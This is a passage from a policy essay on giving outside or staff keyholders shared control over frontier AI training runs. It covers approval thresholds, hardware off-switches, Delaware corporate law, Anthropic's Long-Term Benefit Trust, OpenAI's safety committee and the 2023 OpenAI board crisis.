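| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 10.0% |

If the keyholders are independent, requiring approval from 3 of 5 leads to fewer improper approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring 4 of 5 instead cuts improper approvals by almost nine-tenths but makes wrongful refusals more than nine times as common. Requiring all five blocks two in five proper requests.

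With a 10% chance of shared pressure, moving from 4 of 5 to unanimity lowers improper approvals only from 10.6% to 10.0%, because no threshold helps when all the keyholders give in together. If Tarn instead keeps the 4 of 5 rule and picks keyholders with less in common, so that the chance of shared pressure falls to 2%, improper approvals drop to 2.7% and wrongful refusals stay at 8.1%. Independence is therefore worth more than a higher threshold, at least once the threshold is reasonably high.

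Five employees of one lab would be a weak group by this measure, since they share an employer and perhaps all gain when its share price rises. But outsiders can also fail together if they all rely on the same briefing. Sastry and colleagues observe that people with votes over a training run need to know its relevant features, some of which are trade secrets, so someone has to decide carefully what to tell them. If the lab's leaders make that decision, they could mislead all five keyholders with one document. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a claim about a run without revealing the details behind it. These proofs could confirm how much compute a run uses, but keyholders would still need testers they trust to judge the danger.

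If one of the five seats is empty, the 4 of 5 rule needs all four remaining keyholders, and the chance of refusing a proper request rises from 8.1% to 34%. Under a 3 of 5 rule, that chance rises only to about 5%. A lab that chooses a high threshold needs deputies who can fill an empty seat the same day.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

The people who guard nuclear weapons have divided control for decades. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorized people must generally be present whenever anyone works on a weapon, so that nobody can tamper with it alone. In *Two-man rule*, the historian Wellerstein (2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, which would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both.

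A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Sastry and colleagues cite these locks as a precedent for dividing control over training runs, because unlocking a weapon requires several authorized people.

A Department of Defense directive bars people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that might give them access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. By the same reasoning, the engineers who maintain Tarn's approval software should not be keyholders, because they know how to get around it.

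The two officers who hold nuclear keys are a poor model for shared control of compute, though, because they belong to one chain of command and are supposed to turn their keys when a valid order arrives. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. These controls stop a rogue officer from acting without the president, but they don't stop the president. Shared control of compute has to restrain the person at the top, so the keyholders must be free to refuse even a genuine order from the chief executive.

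A missile crew can also spend an entire career without receiving a real launch order, and a lock that keeps a missile in its silo disrupts nothing on an ordinary day. A data center runs all day, so a lab's keyholders would have to give permission repeatedly. If Tarn's 100-day run needed fresh permission every week, it would need 14 renewals. Using the probabilities above, and treating each decision as independent, the chance of at least one wrongful interruption would be about 11% if 3 of 5 keyholders had to approve and 70% if 4 of 5 did. Keyholders who approved a run last week would usually approve it again, so the real figures should be lower, but the risk would still grow with each renewal.

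Leaders can also improve their chances by repeating a request. If an improper request has a 0.67% chance of success, making it every week for a year would give a 30% chance of at least one success, assuming the keyholders decide afresh each time. A rule that leaders cannot repeat a request without new evidence would address this. Keyholders who approve hundreds of harmless jobs may also stop reading the requests, so it would probably be better to ask them only about the few largest runs and any run that meets the trigger, the stated condition under which they must refuse consent.

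### What researchers have proposed for AI

Sastry and colleagues made the proposal closest to shared control at a lab. They suggested dividing the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties or giving it to a third party. The parties would vote on how to use large amounts of compute, or veto some uses. Chips and software would start a job only after every required party had cryptographically signed it. They named government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible keyholders. They called the idea speculative and thought it might be justified only in extreme scenarios.

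ARCHES describes how rivals could exchange control. If the Alpha Institute worries about what the Beta Institute will do with a new technology, it can give Beta some control over Alpha's use of the technology and get similar control over Beta's. The simplest version is a program that won't run until several users enter their passwords. ARCHES also mentions giving different stakeholders physically separate parts of a system, in case hackers break the cryptography. Mutual control would address the strongest objection to a lab binding itself alone, because neither lab could race ahead while the other paused. But competitors who share control might collude, and ARCHES acknowledges that staying within antitrust law could be difficult.

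Other researchers want to build the controls into the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. This processor would check every job against a set of rules, which could require an unexpired license. Several parties would have to sign any change to the rules. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself permanently, perhaps with a small incendiary charge. The memo's backers believed they could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 with a concentrated effort.

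Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, goes further and spreads thousands of small locks across the chip itself. Each lock controls some minor but essential function, such as routing data, and works as follows:

1. The lock generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
2. The authorizer signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a license.
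3. The lock checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation the lock permits.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the lock blocks its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The chips hold only the public half of the key, so taking one apart would not reveal how to forge a license. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

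The allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip powers on. If a keyholder cut the power and a technician restored it, the chips would stay useless until the authorizer issued new licenses.

But Petrie's off-switch needs protection from its own operators. Someone who stole the signing key could license any number of chips, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. The key also needs backups in different places, because destroying every copy could disable the chips for good. Licenses would last for days so that chips could keep working through a lost connection, and in an emergency someone could bring new licenses on a storage device. Petrie leaves open who should authorize the chips and on what grounds, which are the hardest questions for a lab.

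These controls are more developed in theory than in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control over training runs. Ansari rated that mechanism "speculative", the lowest of four grades. The open questions include who would choose the signatories, how to manage their keys and what to do when a signatory doesn't respond. Ansari rated the flexHEG design and off-switches built into chips one grade higher, as plausible ideas without working prototypes. The paper cites an earlier estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop controls of this type, and another four years to get them into enough data centers.

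Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 checks that its firmware has a valid signature at startup, and Petrie and others have proposed an off-switch that would use existing security hardware like this. It would be quicker to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem, along with protecting trade secrets and coping with the many ways labs connect their chips.

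A lab that wanted to start this year would therefore need cruder tools: signature checks in its own scheduler, a keyholder's lock on the circuit breakers, and an agreement with its cloud companies to suspend its account on request. Ansari rates account suspension as deployable today, and cloud companies routinely suspend accounts. These tools are weaker than special chips against a government with a laboratory, but they might be good enough against a chief executive in a hurry, who would need engineers to bypass them and would find that hard to keep quiet.

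### What a wrongful stop costs

ARCHES warns that any scheme like this is worth having only if the people sharing control don't shut the system down so often that it becomes useless. Widespread doubt about whether the system is working properly could lead them to do so even if everyone acts in good faith.

How often a site can acceptably be stopped depends partly on what each stop costs. Assume that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, including chips, costs $40 billion and lasts five years. That averages about $22 million a day, and each $10 billion change in the assumed price changes that daily figure by about $5.5 million. OpenAI's reported power use and Epoch AI's estimate of the company's computing capacity imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, Tarn's site A, with 600,000 H100 equivalents, would draw about 0.65 gigawatts, and stopping it for a day would waste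 about $14 million worth of hardware. The lab would also lose sales and might fall behind rivals.

Suppose that one request in a hundred is improper, and that Tarn loses one day at site A each time the keyholders wrongly refuse a request and then correct the mistake. If the keyholders act independently, moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 is worth the extra refusals when the average improper approval would do more than about $2 billion of harm. Moving from 4 of 5 to 5 of 5 is worth it only above about $70 billion. If an improper approval had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm would be $10 billion, enough to justify 4 of 5 but not 5 of 5. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the expected harm would be $100 billion, enough to justify 5 of 5. But a lab that kept losing two good requests in five would probably abandon the scheme.

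Some measures make a stop less disruptive rather than rarer. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic for many threats, and proposes hardware that slows AI work by degrees. At half speed, Tarn's remaining 60 days of training would take 120, which would give the keyholders time to examine a doubtful test result without idling the site. Slowing down is not an adequate response to a model that is already dangerous, since it would only delay the harm.

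Aarne and Petrie suggest a different fallback, in which chips whose permission has expired revert to basic rules that still allow small jobs, and perhaps most uses other than AI research. At Tarn, customers could then keep using the existing models while the keyholders argued about the new one. That would remove most of the disruption to outsiders and much of the pressure to give in. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, but a scheduler that sorts jobs by size and purpose could do something similar, though less securely.

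### Do vetoes concentrate power?

Dividing control makes it harder for one actor to impose a risk on everyone else, but Sastry and colleagues point out that it can also give each veto holder enormous power. They note that well-intentioned veto rights have blocked many desirable things, sometimes including the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. A keyholder at a frontier lab could demand money, a change in company policy or favors for a friend in exchange for a signature. The threat would become stronger as hospitals, banks and governments came to depend on the lab's models. ARCHES warns that someone malicious who gained access to a shutdown mechanism could abuse it in this way.

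Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a government that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anyone else's permissions, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept running. A lab would face a similar risk if one of its keyholders had ties to a competitor.

Much of this is an objection to requiring unanimity. If any three of five keyholders can approve a run, a blackmailer needs two accomplices to block it. A keyholder who can only refuse still cannot train a model. A rule that keyholders may refuse only when the trigger applies, and must give their reasons in writing, would also make a self-serving veto easier to spot.

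Some people might want the veto anyway. Aarne and Petrie consider the argument that AI research could affect all of humanity and should therefore proceed only if every major stakeholder consents. They also note that a group that can hold up the system could use that leverage to win more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. The argument is stronger for a few large governments than for five individuals a company has picked, since the individuals represent only themselves.

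ARCHES suggests that access to a shutdown mechanism should be revocable if someone suspects abuse. But if Tarn's leaders can revoke it, they can remove any keyholder who refuses them by claiming to suspect abuse, and control is no longer divided. It would be safer for the other keyholders to decide by a vote that excludes the leaders, and for the accused keyholder's seat to go to a deputy whom the leaders did not choose. Leaders who wanted to remove a keyholder would then have to persuade the same people whose consent they needed for the run.

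## Can a company legally give up control of its data centers?

A company can give up control of its data centers fairly easily, but stopping it from taking control back is much harder. The rule that protects keyholders has to be written in some legal document, and whoever can change that document can remove the keyholders. If Tarn's board adopts a policy that leaders may not dismiss a keyholder, the board can repeal it at the next meeting. A legal arrangement is therefore useful only if changing it requires the consent of someone it does not restrain.

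The table compares five vehicles, mostly under the law of Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated.

| Vehicle | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, plus any class of shares with its own veto | Shareholders | Cancel or forbid a decision that breaks the clause |
| Public benefit status | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | Shareholders above a minimum holding | Very little, if the directors weighed the interests honestly |
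| Controlling trust or nonprofit | Whoever its founding documents name, often its own trustees | For a charity, usually the state attorney general | Stop a clear breach of purpose, but seldom overrule an honest judgment |
| Contract with an outside body | Both parties together | The parties, and sometimes a third party the contract benefits | Award money, or order performance if money would be inadequate |
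| Sale of the site to an entity that leases it back | The new owner and the lab together | Either side | Enforce the conditions in the lease |

### Rules inside the company

Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge except where the charter, the corporation's founding document, provides otherwise. Tarn's charter could therefore require three of five keyholders to approve any training run above a certain size. To delete that clause, the board would propose an amendment and the shareholders would vote on it. If Tarn's founders held most of the votes, they could remove the clause within weeks.

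A special share can prevent this. Tarn would give the share to the keyholders and state in its charter that nobody can change the clause without that share's vote. Anthropic's charter had a similar protection before the company went public. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that nobody could convert the oversight trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The drafting has to be thorough, because a company can sometimes get rid of a special share by merging into a shell company with a different charter. Keyholders who exercise powers that normally belong to the board might also owe shareholders the same duties as directors, which could make them nervous about refusing a profitable run.

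Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it safer for directors to share control, since shareholders would have trouble suing them over lost profits. By contrast, the law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had turned down Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him.

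However, public benefit status does not oblige directors to share control or keep any particular promise. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to enforce it. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if the company is worth more than a trillion dollars, so a safety group could buy enough to sue. It would probably lose, because judges defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

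The rules of a trust or nonprofit that controls the company's board can be harder for leaders to change, but its trustees can choose not to act. If it is a charity, the state attorney general can sue when it abandons its purpose. But it would be hard to prove, using evidence that experts dispute, that the trustees abandoned that purpose by failing to stop one training run.

### Why a contract is weaker than it looks

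Suppose Tarn signs a contract with Wren, an invented nonprofit, promising not to train any model above a certain size without Wren's consent. Tarn cannot change the contract alone, but the two can agree to cancel it at any time, including the day a bad test result arrives. Tarn might offer Wren $50 million for its other work, and Wren's directors might sincerely conclude that the money would do more good than the veto. The contract could delay any cancellation by a year, but Tarn and Wren could agree to cancel that provision too.

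The contract is stronger if other people can enforce it. Under general American contract law, two parties can usually take back a benefit they promised to a third party until the third party has relied on it, sued over it or accepted it at their request. Tarn would therefore want several beneficiaries with different interests, all of whom had formally accepted. A rival lab would be hard to buy off because it loses if Tarn gets ahead, but it would also have reason to obstruct harmless runs.

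A state attorney general is another candidate. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI made formal commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 so that it could restructure itself. The main commitment was to put safety decisions before financial considerations. An attorney general has no programs for a lab to fund, but can lose an election, lose interest or agree to softer terms.

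Even if a court upholds the contract, its remedy may not deter Tarn's leaders from breaking it. Courts usually award money to cover the other side's loss. Wren loses nothing measurable when Tarn trains a dangerous model, so it might win one dollar. Tarn could agree in advance to pay $500 million, but courts refuse to enforce sums that look like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss. And leaders who expected to gain $3 billion from the run would pay the $500 million anyway. Damages only add a known amount to L, the leaders' loss in the earlier inequality. A judge could instead order Tarn to stop. Anyone who defied the order would be in contempt of court, and the judge could raise the fines every day or jail the people responsible.

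Courts are more willing to forbid an act than to order a complicated one that they would have to supervise, which makes a veto easier to enforce. Time is the bigger problem, because Wren would have to learn about the run, hire lawyers and persuade a judge that the test results justified an emergency order. On day 40, Tarn's run has 60 days left, and a full trial could easily take a year.

If Wren also has a lock on the circuit breakers, the machines are already off when the dispute reaches court, and Tarn has to persuade the judge. Physical control is valuable largely because it changes who has to go to court and who suffers from the delay.

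### May directors promise to obey someone else?

Delaware directors are supposed to use their own judgment on the company's behalf, so it is unclear whether they can validly give an outsider a veto. The leading case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company, which signed an agreement in 2014 giving its chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most company decisions. A pension fund sued, and in February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held the challenged provisions void, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* recounts. But the court accepted that the same provisions would have been valid in the company's charter, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

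The decision conflicted with common practice, and the legislature soon changed the law. According to DLA Piper (2026), a provision that took effect on August 1, 2024 authorized the types of agreements that the court had rejected. A company can now promise its current or future shareholders not to take certain actions, or not to take them without the consent of a named person or body. Tarn could sell Wren a few shares and then sign an agreement that gives the five keyholders a veto. Such an agreement cannot contradict the charter, and the directors still owe their duties to shareholders.

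In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision without ruling on whether the agreement was lawful. It held that the provisions were at most voidable, meaning they stood until someone successfully challenged them. Governance Intelligence explains that the agreement was not beyond the company's power, because the company could have lawfully reached the same result by another route. The pension fund had waited nearly nine years to sue, which the court found too long by analogy with a three-year time limit.

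A lab that signs a keyholder agreement openly can therefore expect legal challenges to the whole agreement to become much harder after about three years, but challenges to particular uses of it will remain possible. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that Moelis shareholders can still bring claims based on specific circumstances. A lab's shareholders might likewise sue over the first veto that cost them serious money, which is when the keyholders would most need the agreement to hold. A veto over only the largest training runs would be easier to defend than Moelis's because it leaves the board in charge of most of the business, although at a frontier lab those runs are among the board's most important decisions.

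### Selling the site and leasing it back

Tarn could go further and sell site A to a separate entity, which would lease it back on the condition that keyholders approve large runs. If ordinary investors owned the entity, they could drop the condition whenever Tarn offered them enough. A safer owner would be a trust whose terms forbid its trustees to sell the site back or waive the condition. Delaware allows trusts that serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and allows someone to be appointed to enforce them. Tarn could not rewrite the condition, though the trustees could still interpret it leniently.

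A lease also gives the tenant rights. Unless the lease allows it, a landlord who cuts off a paying tenant would owe damages, and a judge might order the power back on. The lease therefore has to say when the owner may stop the machines and who decides whether those conditions are met. It should also say that the machines stay off during a dispute. Otherwise Tarn could seek an emergency order to restart them and finish the run before the case was over. Whether the police would help the owner or the tenant at the gate is a separate question.

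The entity would need to own the chips as well as the building, or Tarn could truck the chips elsewhere. Tarn's agreements with the cloud companies at sites B and C would need the same condition, or Tarn could restart the run there.

One precedent is the conservation easement, in which a landowner gives a charity the permanent right to forbid building on the land. Under American state statutes, it binds every later owner. Those statutes protect things like farmland, wildlife habitat and historic buildings, so a lab that wanted an equally durable restriction on a data center would have to rely on ordinary property and contract law. A court would be less certain to uphold that restriction decades later.

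### What lenders and landlords can insist on

Creditors and landlords already have claims on much of this property. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases.

A data center's lender typically takes a mortgage on the land and a claim on the equipment and the rent. The loan agreement usually forbids the borrower to sell the site, or give anyone else rights over it, without the lender's consent. If Tarn had borrowed to build site A, it would need that consent before putting a keyholder's lock on the breakers. If the lenders later foreclosed, a keyholder whose rights were newer than the mortgage could lose them, unless the lenders had promised in writing to respect them. A keyholder could also lose its rights if the company went bankrupt,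 because an American company in bankruptcy can often drop a burdensome contract and leave the other side with a claim for money. A keyholder who owns the site is in a better position than one who only has a contract.

Lenders mainly want their money, though, and might accept keyholders if payments continued during a stop. At the $40 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier, site A would have cost about $26 billion. Suppose Tarn borrowed 70% of that at 7% a year. The interest would be about $3.5 million a day, or $105 million for a 30-day pause. If Tarn put six months of interest in reserve, roughly $640 million, a stop would not by itself cause it to miss an interest payment, and lenders would have much less reason to side with leaders who wanted to restart. Landlords might accept a similar reserve for rent. The reserves would tie up a lot of money, but they would also make it harder for the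 lab to claim it couldn't afford a pause.

### The case that a lab cannot bind itself

On a more pessimistic view, the law probably offers no reliable way for an AI company to promise not to race. The example is a lab that promises never to have the best model and to destroy itself if it takes the lead. For nearly every mechanism the lab might use, either someone can undo it or a court will refuse to enforce it. Withholding consent to a training run is much milder than self-destruction, so some of these objections carry little weight there.

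| Device | Objection | Does it apply to a power to withhold consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | The company can change it, and a judge would probably allow this even if the charter forbade it, as long as shareholders agreed | Yes for an ordinary clause; much less if an outsider's special share must also agree |
| Nonprofit owner | Its board can decide not to enforce the promise | Yes, though several independent keyholders are harder to win over than one board |
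| Destroying weights or chips | The government would probably prevent it, especially if creditors went unpaid | Mostly no, because a stop destroys nothing; a government might still object to a long one |
| Handing money to creditors | The company can renegotiate the debt | Yes, for any keyholder who would waive the rule for a payment |
| Wiping out the shareholders | Judges distrust the deliberate destruction of shareholder value | Partly; a pause can be very costly, but directors can defend it as managing a risk |
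| Locked shares for a trusted outsider, released if the lab races | This might work legally, but the outsider would have billions of reasons to excuse the race | Only if keyholders have a financial stake |

The argument is most persuasive about the people who would have to enforce the promise. A court might well uphold the special share or the locked stock, but it can't make the holder use it. Keyholders without a financial stake avoid the most obvious temptation, but they could still want the lab's goodwill or come to agree with its leaders that a particular run is too important to stop.

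Under this argument, the trigger must also be unambiguous and never go off by mistake. This requirement is reasonable for a company that would destroy itself, because it could not undo the error. But if keyholders wrongly stop site A, they can correct the mistake, and Tarn loses only time and money. Shared control can therefore work with a vaguer trigger, if someone can review a refusal quickly.

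Finally, the people a lab could most trust to be keyholders may not want the job, because the lab or its shareholders could sue a keyholder who refused consent. Few people would accept unless the lab promised to pay their legal costs, even if the lab itself sued them.

### Two bodies that already have formal power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who help choose the company's directors. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust owns a special share that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's executives picked the original trustees, according to TIME, and the trustees now elect their own successors. They include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, whose appointment was announced in January (Anthropic, 2026). The astrophysicist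 Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The Trust cannot itself block a training run. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's filing also rules out any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To stop a run, trustees would need directors willing to order the stop, and managers and engineers willing to obey. The directors also owe duties to shareholders, whoever appointed them. Anthropic has disclosed nothing that gives the trustees an administrator account, a lock on a breaker or a key to the model weights.

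Even the Trust's majority on the board may depend on the founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee.

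An empty board seat had already weakened the Trust before the IPO. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and loops noted that the Trust had still not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

The founders can also abolish the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. The law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees over, for example, whether to delay a model a few months for extra tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Employees held an estimated $232 billion of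 Anthropic's stock at the time of NPR's report, so the vote would affect their own wealth. A keyholder scheme that could be abolished by the same kind of vote would have the same weakness.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, but at a later stage. According to O'Brien, its four members can halt a new model's release or have OpenAI delay it until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI chose the chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, and the other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter can attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

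A power to block releases does not cover a model that is dangerous during training, or one that the lab uses only internally. If Tarn had a committee like OpenAI's, the committee could only respond to the run on day 40 by warning the leaders that it would not let them sell the result. O'Brien describes no power over the machines, and the data centers mostly belong to OpenAI's suppliers. A halt therefore depends on managers carrying out the committee's decision. They may well do so, since ignoring it would openly override the committee and could lead the attorneys general to intervene.

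Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee uses its power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the public can learn what the committee decided about it only if OpenAI or the committee discloses the decision.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A company could not abolish the committee by amending its charter, which would fix the main legal weakness of voluntary committees. But the members would presumably still come from a board that founders and investors had chosen, and they would still depend on the company's engineers to stop anything.

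Anthropic could make its Trust a real keyholder without a new law. It would have to program its scheduler to refuse to run the largest jobs without the trustees' signatures, and put that requirement in its charter so that removing it would require the vote of the Trust's special share. It would also have to take away the founders' power to abolish the Trust, and give the trustees technical staff who could read a test report without relying on the company's summary.

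## Could a subset of the staff hold control?

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, some of a lab's employees already hold administrator accounts, understand the test results and can reach the circuit breakers. If a group of them acted as keyholders, the lab would not have to show its trade secrets to outsiders, and the group could respond within minutes. But these employees would be restraining the same leaders who hire and promote them, set their pay and can dismiss them. Many employees also own shares that would probably lose value if training stopped.

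*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that staff have more power than this suggests. It repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. A lab cannot replace such people quickly, so its leaders have reason to listen to them. It suggests that employees could use this leverage to win a seat on the board or a works council, an elected body that advises management. It also concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that leaders control the budgets.

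### Which employees should hold the keys?

The table compares four ways of choosing staff keyholders. The ratings are rough judgments, since no lab is known to have tried any of these methods.

| Keyholders | Knowledge of what is running | Independence from leaders | Independence from one another | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | High; often sees bad results first | Low; leaders set its budget and choose its head | Low; same managers and same tests | Minutes |
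| Data-center operators and guards | Low; they see machines, not jobs | Moderate if another company employs them | Low within one site | Seconds to minutes |
| Elected delegates | Varies with who wins | Moderate if the ballot is secret | Moderate; one faction may win every seat | Hours |
| Employees drawn by lot | Low to moderate without a briefing | Moderate; leaders employ them but cannot pick them | Highest of the four | Hours for a standing panel, days for a new one |

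The safety team is the natural choice because its members know what the tests mean, but if they both run the tests and hold the keys, nobody checks their work. Leaders can also change the team's membership without firing anyone, because frustrated people leave. In May 2024 two safety leaders quit OpenAI, and TIME reported that one of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If they had been keyholders, OpenAI's management could have replaced them with more agreeable colleagues.

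Operators and guards are better suited to enforcing a decision than to making one. A technician who knows nothing about the model can still refuse to restore power until five keyholders have sent valid signatures. At a rented site, the lab's chief executive cannot dismiss that technician directly, but the technician's employer wants to keep the lab as a customer and may give in if the lab complains.

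Elected delegates would have their colleagues' support, which would make them awkward to dismiss. But the voters own shares too, and leaders can campaign for candidates they like.

Drawing names by lot makes it harder for leaders to know whom to win over. Tarn could draw five people every three months from the technical staff, leaving out anyone who works on the run or reports directly to the chief executive. If leaders had already won over a fifth of the pool, the chance of drawing at least four of their supporters would be 0.67%, as in the earlier table, but it would rise to 92% if they had won over nine-tenths. A lottery therefore protects a lab only when its staff are divided, and staff are sometimes nearly unanimous.

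### What OpenAI's staff did in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend. It announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its oversight, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chair but wanted him to stay on as president. He quit the same day.

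Testimony in a 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Altman revealed more about the directors' reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Few employees can have known this when they had to take sides.

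By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive on Friday, but on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI lab.

That day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated them. About 500 signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

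The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". According to Fan and Nguyen, the signers also rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety. They complained that the board had told managers allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That may have been a fair reading of the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first, but it gave the staff little reason to support the board.

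Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The letter said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Microsoft also owned the data centers that OpenAI used, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly promised the new group the resources it needed. The staff could therefore expect chips as well as salaries. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff. The Guardian quoted one researcher's warning that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned.

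The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, which the dismissal seemed likely to wreck. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because loyalty to Altman and anger at the board were also reasons to sign the letter. Even Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, signed it, and he later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a stake in the company, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

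On November 22 Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman later rejoined the board. The staff's threat had been decisive, and they had used it against the board, which was supposed to check the chief executive.

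The letter does not show that OpenAI's staff would have approved a dangerous training run, because the board had not told them of any danger and many may have thought it was just doing its job badly. But a dispute over a pause could easily look similar, with evidence that most employees cannot see, a falling share price and a rival offering jobs. If OpenAI had drawn five keyholders at random from its 770 employees, there would have been an 86% chance that all five had signed the letter. The chance of drawing at least two non-signers, enough to block a run under a 4 of 5 rule, would have been less than 1%. More employees might have expressed doubts in a secret ballot, since colleagues could see who had signed the letter.

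The directors also hurt their own case by explaining so little. A lab with staff keyholders should therefore let those keyholders tell every employee why they refused, except for details that would help someone misuse the model. Otherwise, employees would hear only the leaders' explanation.

### When employees ask for restraint

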